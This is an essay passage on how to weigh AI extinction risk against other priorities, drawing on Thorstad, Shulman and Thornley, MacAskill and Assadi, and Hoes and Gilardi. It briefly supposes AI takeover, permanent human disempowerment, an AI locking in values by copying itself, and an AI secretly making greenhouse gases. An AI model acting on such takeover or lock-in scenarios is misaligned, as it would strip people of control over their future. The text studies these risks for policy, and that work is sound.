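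The second reason comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the pessimists mainly fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a country that learned to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

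The third is that people will spread to other planets. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take over the Earth and then fail to defeat a few settlers on Mars.

### Whether AI could end the danger

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that AI itself could end the time of perils. For people who worry mainly about AI, this is the most important one. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that nuclear war threatens people for as long as the weapons exist, whereas the arrival of superintelligence is a transition, and if people survive it, the danger may not return. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might also protect people from engineered diseases and other threats.

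Even if AI stops being a danger after the transition, other risks could keep the future unsafe. Suppose that 15 points of this century's 20 per cent risk come from AI and vanish after the transition, while the other five remain in every later century. Survival is then worth 20 centuries, and cutting this century's total risk by a tenth is worth only 0.4 of a century. For that cut to be worth anywhere near 200 centuries, AI would also have to remove nearly all the other risks and keep doing so for thousands of centuries.

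A system that could prevent anyone, anywhere, from building a pathogen or a rival AI would need enormous power over people. They might lose its protection if they were able to switch it off, but without that ability they might have permanently lost control of their future. So the safety that makes preventing extinction so valuable might require something close to permanent disempowerment. People might keep real influence, for example if the system enforced a few prohibitions and left everything else to them, but that would also have to go right.

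The possibility also affects which efforts are most valuable. If only a well-aligned superintelligence can end the time of perils, postponing superintelligence by a century adds little to the chance of lasting safety unless people use the time to make the transition safer.

Defenders of priority don't need to be confident that AI will make the world safe. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests, as a subjective judgement, a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after this century and a 95 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. The cut that was worth a tenth of a century would then be worth about ten centuries, nearly all of it from the case where the risk falls.

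Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. If the yearly risk of extinction is one in 1,000, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000. If the yearly risk is one in 10,000, the chance is about 37 per cent. Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely should put the chance at 18 per cent.

The risk doesn't have to fall suddenly, either. In the discussion of *Rule high stakes in, not out*, a reader objected that giving the time of perils a small probability might be no more overconfident than giving it a large one. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that the future stays enormously valuable even if the risk only declines in inverse proportion to the number of centuries, such as 20 per cent in the first century, 10 in the second and 6.7 in the third. Humanity would then have about a 3 per cent chance of lasting a billion years,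 and cutting the first century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent would add roughly 10,000 centuries to its expected survival time.

These replies greatly weaken Thorstad's argument as a reason for dismissing the long future, because he would have to be nearly certain that risk will stay high. But the size of the benefit still depends on a guess. If a person lowers her credence in lasting safety from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the value of the effort falls from about ten centuries to about one, and she can't tell from the evidence which credence is right.

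### Cumulative risk and shrinking populations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises how writers estimate the future that prevention would save. Bostrom, for example, calculates that if 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

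Bostrom's calculation works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below two in a million, about 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists give for this century. A numerically tiny reduction in total risk therefore requires an enormous improvement in safety, most of it in centuries that people today can hardly influence. His arithmetic is correct, but a government can't achieve the reduction he describes by funding a small improvement to a laboratory.

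Another mistake is to ignore risks other than the one an effort addresses. Thorstad considers a proposed $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent. In one version of the original estimate, the programme costs $18 to $50 for each year of life it saves. If the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, and if the programme helps only in this century, to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. So someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a reason to value work on pandemics less, because the people that work saves may not live long.

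The third mistake, common in long-run estimates, is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, compared with more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below two for decades. If it settles at 1.66 worldwide, a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If we count 30 billion future people as well as the eight billion now alive, the AI safety programme would save 380,000 lives at about $2,600 each, again close to the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

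A trend in birth rates over a few decades is a weak guide to the next thousand years. Families that have many children might come to make up more of the population, though Thorstad replies that their descendants often don't have many children themselves. His projection also leaves out digital people, whose numbers would depend on computers rather than on how many children women want. But an AI that killed everyone might create digital people itself, so human extinction would not necessarily prevent them from existing.

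*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that humanity's future might be extremely valuable even if it is short. Very advanced technology might create an enormous amount of happiness in a short time, before the next catastrophe. This is possible, but the paper concedes that it may favour settling space faster. If safety will never last, reaching that happiness sooner could be better than spending years on precautions.

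### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

The same reply also argues that even a slight chance of infinite value in the far future would outweigh everything else. This is fanaticism, the view that a minute probability of an enormous gain can override any certain good. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let the 1,000 die without saving anyone else.

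Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and she accepts. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability of getting them by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and she dies that night.

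Every way of ranking such gambles has to accept one of three uncomfortable results:

- Reckless theories imply that for any sure benefit, however good, an arbitrarily unlikely prize can be better if it is large enough.
- Timid theories imply that at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a very slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitive theories allow the last ticket to be worse than the first, although each ticket was better than the one before.

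Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, and timid if there is one. Both recklessness and timidity have strange effects. A reckless person would give up any finite good for the smallest chance of an infinite one. A limit may stop astronomical numbers from deciding everything, but if happy lives add less and less value as total value approaches the limit, then whether we should take a risk to save humanity could depend on how many happy beings live in galaxies we will never reach.

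In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) answers that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can abandon it where it gives bad results. He is right that nobody has to accept a formula's absurd results, but the paradox doesn't depend on the expected-value formula. Someone who abandons the formula and still ranks all the tickets will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, and someone who refuses to rank them has no advice for a government that must choose.

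For AI, it matters a great deal whether the risk is 10 per cent or one in a billion. At one in a billion, removing the risk would save eight of the people now alive in expectation, and only an immense future could make doing so a priority. At 10 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth would save 80 million. That cut amounts to a one in a hundred chance of preventing a disaster, and people take chances of that size and smaller seriously when they buy insurance. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, and they point out that cyclists sensibly wear helmets against a risk of one in a million.

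The relevant probability is the chance that an effort makes the difference, which can be tiny even when the risk is high. If spending $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, giving $10,000 has a one in ten billion chance. Greaves and MacAskill concede that fanaticism may be a problem for individuals when the probabilities are this small. But it would be odd if 100,000 such donors were each acting fanatically when the $1 billion they gave together was a reasonable investment.

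Even if the risk from AI is high, the calculation still includes a second small probability. The largest estimates of the future's value depend on unlikely possibilities, such as settling the galaxy. A person with excellent reasons to worry about AI may therefore still have to rely on one of those possibilities to show that nothing else compares with it.

### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

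Agencies first estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. This $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would give up for safety, not the price of a person's life.

Suppose a programme reduces by 0.1 percentage points the risk that all 335 million Americans die. It saves 335,000 lives in expectation, which are worth about $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. For people now alive, high risk no longer cancels out. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth ten times as much to them as cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth, however dangerous the next century will be.

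Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only disasters that kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the three and put the average American's risk of dying in such a disaster within a decade at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and that they think would reduce the probability of a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points.

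A disaster of this size might spare many Americans, so they assume it would kill five in nine. They also use a low value of $7 million per life and discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year for ten years. The measures are still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more likely, and less cautious figures for the value of a life and the discount rate, the benefits exceed $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

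The main weakness is the 0.1-point estimate. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. On their cautious valuation, the measures would cost more than they are worth if the true figure were below about 0.06 points. The value of a statistical life may also be less reliable for such large risks. Agencies derive it from much smaller ones, and $3.4 trillion amounts to $10,000 for every American, including children, which many families could not afford.

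Most of the $400 billion in the calculation would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious valuation, this smaller sum would be justified if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Anyone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe in the coming decade at even 1 per cent could accept this spending without believing that safety research works particularly well, because it would need to prevent fewer than one such catastrophe in 600.

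Spending should stop when the next measure costs more than the added safety is worth. Suppose, hypothetically, that a first package of measures costs $100 billion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a second costs $300 billion and cuts it by a further 0.02, and a third costs $1 trillion and cuts it by another 0.01. If each 0.1-point reduction is worth $3.4 trillion, the second package is worth nearly $700 billion and the government should buy it, but the third is worth only about $340 billion and the government should not. A strong longtermist who expected 100 trillion future lives would buy the third package too, since it would save an expected ten billion lives at $100 each, and would keep spending well beyond that.

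Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason for governments not to follow strong longtermism. It could require them to pay scientists large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields, maintain underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for it all. Voters would not tolerate this for long. They also think the extra spending would add little safety, because governments would take the best measures first and each measure makes the others less effective. If one measure halves the chance that an engineered disease spreads and another halves the chance that a spreading disease destroys civilisation, either alone removes half of the original risk, but adding the second removes only another quarter.

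The limit is higher if countries share the cost. A measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points fails Shulman and Thornley's cautious test for the United States alone, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries whose citizens all benefit. The limit may also have to rise if people still want more protection for later generations once the cheap measures are in place. But Greaves and Tarsney note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the usual arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal version. They don't show that the far future would still determine nearly all our choices after society had invested heavily in protecting it.

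Cost-benefit analysis gives little support to refuges, because they would save few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would justify some further spending by counting what citizens are willing to pay out of moral commitment. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but the government would spend more only after they succeeded.

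## How extinction compares with other harms and risks from AI

Work to prevent extinction might displace more than bed nets and pensions. People who want AI to turn out well could instead try to prevent bad futures in which humans survive, reduce the harm that AI does now, or guard against other threats to humanity.

### Bad futures with human survivors

Bostrom's Maxipok rule gives priority to avoiding existential catastrophe, which includes some futures in which humans survive, such as one where a misaligned superintelligence keeps a few humans much as we keep giant pandas. But a future that is permanently 5 per cent worse than it could have been doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, so someone who followed the rule strictly would do nothing to prevent it.

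MacAskill and Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), argue that following Maxipok could do harm. In their example, small groups of terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. The government would also permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet Maxipok favours the government.

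The example works only if the danger is brief. Suppose the 1 per cent risk returned every century and only the government could remove it. Humanity could then expect about 99 more centuries without the government, compared with 10,000 centuries at 95 per cent of their value with it, assuming no other dangers for a million years. The government would be a much better choice. Bostrom also calls Maxipok a rule of thumb, so his critics need to show that exceptions are common, not just that one exists.

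Whether they are common depends on how much the possible futures differ in value. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strong version of this assumption Dichotomy. If nearly all futures are worth either about 0 or about 100, and nobody can bring about one worth 60, then the only way to improve our prospects is to make the good futures more likely. MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons for believing Dichotomy and find none strong enough.

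The first is that any society good enough to survive might gradually approach the best possible form. An immortal dictator would be an exception, because he could learn what was good and not care, or refuse to hear arguments that might change his mind. A subtler version is that once people are rich enough to have all they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good might decide how they use the rest. But some people's selfish wants may never run out, since a person could keep collecting galaxies. Others might sincerely try to do good but be wrong about what is good, for example by filling space with temples to their god.

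The second reason is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and most decent futures would nearly reach it. If we were guaranteed a future in which 100 billion happy, free people lived on a restored Earth and beyond it, few of us would give it up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction. There doesn't seem to be a similar limit to how bad a future can be, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If there is no such limit, some bad futures could be enormously worse than others, and making the worst ones less bad could matter more than preventing extinction.

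The third is that the best use of matter and energy might be thousands of times better than any other, in which case only futures devoted to it would be worth much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness increase roughly with the logarithm of physical intensity, and there are signs that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic.

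They argue that Dichotomy could fail even if the third claim is true, because different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If groups devoted to the best use held 30 per cent of the resources, the future would have about 30 per cent of the greatest possible value, and raising their share to 31 per cent would do a great deal of good without preventing a catastrophe. This is their most persuasive argument, but it is weaker if thousands of independent groups divide space, because the differences between them might average out and leave little for anyone today to influence.

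Someone could also defend a focus on extinction by arguing that only extinction is permanent, since empires and moral views eventually change. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because software can store copies of itself in many places and check that its goals haven't changed. Territory in space may also be easy to defend because stars are so far apart, so the first settlers' values could persist. They think this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. But no institution has lasted for even a tiny fraction of the time they have in mind, and an AI that kept learning might reinterpret its constitution.

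If they are right, people could do lasting good by delaying or improving irreversible decisions. MacAskill and Assadi suggest expiry dates for major treaties, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and rules that keep any one country or company from dominating advanced AI.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, compares the two kinds of work with a simple model:

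expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if humanity survives

"Surviving" here means avoiding extinction and other near-total losses, such as permanent disempowerment. The best future people could feasibly achieve has a value of 1.

Suppose humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving, and the future would be worth 0.1 if it does. The expected value of the future is 0.09. Removing all the risk would raise the expected value to 0.1, a gain of 0.01. Raising the value of the surviving future from 0.1 to 0.2 would instead raise the expected value to 0.18, a gain of 0.09. The table shows how the comparison changes with other starting points.

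| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from making the surviving future ideal | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill's views are close to the third row. Someone who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not, and that survivors would probably build something close to the best possible world, belongs in the first row and should worry more about survival. People who disagree about how good the future is likely to be therefore can't use the model to settle the question. For anyone who expects the future to have negative value, improving the chance of survival makes things worse.

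Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, adds that the two factors may be linked. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 0.01. On average the risk is 20 per cent and the future is worth 0.1. But if people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save is then worth only 0.019 on average, about a fifth of the 0.1 that the simple model implies.

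The main objection is that nobody knows how to make the distant future better. Forethought accepts that its case would probably fail here. A foundation can stockpile masks or pay for safety research without anyone's permission, but rules on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems require governments to agree. Most people want to stay alive, so they may support work against extinction once they understand the danger. Few care as much about whether distant galaxies are used well, and some may oppose rights for AI systems out of self-interest. Superintelligence may also arrive before a new field can produce anything useful.

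Forethought replies that work on AI takeover looked as hopeless a decade ago, and that people can start on smaller versions of the problems, such as deciding who may mine asteroids. It guesses that mediocre futures involve about 100 times as much lost value as catastrophes do, and that work on improving such futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected but also 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on preventing catastrophes. Taken literally, even the least favourable of these figures would make work on mediocre futures ten times as valuable. Forethought concludes only that the two are of similar priority, which is sensible because the estimate multiplies three guesses together.

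Several participants in *Discussion Thread*, an online debate held in March 2025, thought improving the future was more important than preventing extinction, but much harder. One added that a vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, whereas preventing extinction is good on most moral views. The participants had trouble agreeing on the question because the organisers had defined extinction in the wide sense, as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, and one deliberately ignored this definition.

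Defenders of Maxipok can also reply that a permanently mediocre future already counts as an existential catastrophe. That depends on what the future is compared with. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 0.09, as in the first example, and then settles permanently at 0.1. This is arguably an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, since humanity has lost nine tenths of its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers definitions that instead include any event roughly as bad as premature extinction. Settling at 0.1 would not qualify under these, because the future is then worth slightly more than its earlier expected value. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition can keep Maxipok and still work on mediocre futures, but the rule then no longer favours preventing extinction over improving the future humanity would have if it survived.

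This dispute is mainly between people who think it matters whether future generations exist. An equivalence theorist, who sees no loss if they never exist, could still care a great deal about a permanent tyranny, because it would have victims. If she accepts that a policy can wrong people who would not have existed without it, she may think preventing such a tyranny matters far more than preventing a painless end to humanity.

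### Harms that AI already causes

Many critics think talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography, misinformation and job losses. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took this view. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* reports, it likened the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and suggested that they weaken the case for regulating technology companies.

The critics fear several kinds of distraction. The UK House of Lords has said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and terrorist content. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when wealthy people in the global North treat extinction as the most important risk, they draw investment into a digital economy that harms people in poorer countries, and overlook suffering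 that already exists.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim as it applies to the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone.

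Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

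| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
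| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second study supports the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of alarming coverage, and participants could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them.

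Governments and foundations do have to choose which harms to work on. Suppose a regulator moves 20 of its 50 specialists from investigating biased hiring software to testing powerful new models. Job applicants lose protection even if every voter cares about them as much as before. But public alarm about extinction might instead persuade the government to hire 50 more specialists, some of whom would investigate hiring software. A company could also campaign for rules on future superintelligence while quietly opposing a law that would make it liable for discrimination today, and public surveys would not reveal it. To find out whether any of this happens, researchers would have to compare budgets, enforcement and lobbying before and after politicians began to talk about extinction.

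Even if the two causes compete for money, the critics must still show that the present harms deserve it more. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $10 million of AI safety work would reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million. If only people now alive count, that saves 800 lives in expectation. Suppose the same money could protect 50,000 people from unfair decisions about jobs and loans. Reasonable people could disagree about which is better. If 100 trillion future lives count too, the safety work saves ten million lives in expectation and is clearly the better use of the money.

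But some present harms are wrongs that somebody has a duty to stop, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. For example, a bank that rejects borrowers because of their race can't excuse itself by donating to AI safety research.

Present harms and extinction risks are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. *Extinction of the human species* lists AI-assisted warfare and military escalation among the routes to global catastrophe. Job losses are an economic problem now, and they are also the first stage of the gradual route to extinction that Kulveit describes.

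### Vivid threats and dull ones

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, fear that superintelligence draws attention away from climate change. They extend the idea of charisma to dangers. The sociologist Max Weber used it for leaders whom people treat as having superhuman powers. Conservationists know that the public cares more about Siberian tigers than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Similarly, Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, is more gripping than slowly worsening weather. The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", which would mean that people who worry more about Skynet must worry less about something else.

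Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic causes of changes in how much people worry about a danger. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, and an extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a successful film. The television series *The Last of Us* made many people wonder whether a fungus could wipe out humanity, but it gave them no evidence that one could. A paper showing that such fungi had begun to infect mice would have given them some evidence. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities are an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about AI, but suspect that films account for part of the increase in worry.

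An expert quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly says that superintelligence is easy to talk about because of its vivid stories, which doesn't show that it is the greatest risk. That is true, but it doesn't show that people worry about it too much either. Agar and Vilaça don't estimate how dangerous superintelligence is, so they can't tell whether films have pushed worry above the right level or closer to it. They accept that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a scientifically absurd film about a sudden ice age, usefully increased concern about the climate. The *Terminator* films could have usefully increased concern about AI in the same way.

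Their distinction applies equally to people who dismiss the danger. Someone who laughs at extinction by AI because it reminds her of a film, or rejects the idea because she dislikes the people who warn about it, has also been moved by something other than evidence. Agar and Vilaça themselves recall that in 1910 people feared what would happen when the Earth passed through the tail of Halley's Comet. That false alarm makes a memorable story, but it is not evidence about AI.

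*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that people who worry needlessly about a threat to the species waste some effort, whereas people who wrongly ignore one may lose everything, so sceptics need much stronger evidence than those who raise the alarm. It suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. The argument is a good reason to investigate extinction by AI, but it applies equally to engineered pathogens, so it doesn't help a government decide how to divide its money between them.

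Hoes and Gilardi found that concern about catastrophe rose without a consistent fall in concern about other harms, which is some evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry, at least over a few minutes. Their ratings covered only harms from AI, though, so concern about climate change might still fall. Climate change is a weaker extinction threat than Agar and Vilaça imply, because RAND's researchers judged that ordinary warming would leave survivors. It could still kill a great many people, and Greaves mentions that extreme warming might permanently reduce how many people the Earth can support.

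As a remedy, Agar and Vilaça propose "imagination insurance", in which people list as many threats as they can before assessing any in detail, with help from cultures whose stories don't come from Hollywood. The idea came partly from Agar's 2019 visit to Tonga, where people thought about the future in ways entirely unfamiliar to him. A longer list would help with dangers that nobody has noticed, but it would help less with climate change and pandemics, which are already well known and which many people would rather not think about.

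Benthall argues that if an AI-designed supervirus is possible, someone may eventually design one without AI, so the world will need public health institutions and strict liability for the makers either way. This is a strong argument for preparing against the virus directly. But AI still matters because it could make the virus arrive sooner. If the virus came in 2030 instead of 2060, for example, people would have 30 fewer years to prepare.

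### Measures that serve several aims

Some measures would be worthwhile whatever one believes about the risk from AI. In Scientific American, Vermeer of RAND recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that heat the planet and improving pandemic surveillance. Each would remove or weaken a means by which an AI could kill people, and would also protect against human malice and error. Monitoring potent greenhouse gases has a good chance of working, because an AI would need to produce a few hundred million tonnes of them in secret to make the Earth uninhabitable.

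A measure's combined benefits can justify its cost even if no single benefit would. Suppose a disease surveillance network costs $10 billion and prevents $8 billion of damage from natural outbreaks. If it also reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. At $1 million per life, that is worth another $8 billion. Someone who considered only natural outbreaks, or only extinction, would reject the network, but together the benefits exceed the cost by $6 billion.

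Vermeer also argues that even people who doubt that AI could cause extinction should support AI safety research, because careful development would reduce smaller and more certain harms. He is right about some of these harms. A method that reveals how a model reaches its decisions, for example, could expose both a hidden plan and a hidden bias against women. But an AI that reliably does what its owner wants can still put people out of work, and an army could use it to kill more efficiently. Safety research reduces such harms only if someone also sets rules for how owners may use their systems.

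### Where the aims conflict

Preventing extinction can make tyranny more likely. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a world government. They want control of advanced AI to stay widely distributed, which protects against tyranny but leaves more developers who could each cause extinction by mistake. The right balance depends on which outcome is more likely and how bad each would be.

A long pause in AI development creates the clearest conflict, because people would give up benefits they could otherwise have had. Vermeer opposes shutting AI down for this reason. He says it would make sense only if people didn't care much about the benefits, and that they shouldn't forgo them to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". That is too strong, because people can care a great deal about the benefits and still give some up for a large enough reduction in risk, just as a patient who badly wants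 a new drug may wait for trial results.

Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would delay medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, those ten million deaths would be worth accepting if the pause cut the risk of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. If we also count 100 trillion future lives, a cut of one in ten million would be enough. The calculation leaves out every other benefit of AI and Bostrom's point that a pause can go wrong and increase the risk.

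A pause in AI development would reduce some present harms more than others. Workers would have longer to retrain and armies would get new weapons more slowly, but a bank could keep using a biased model it already had.
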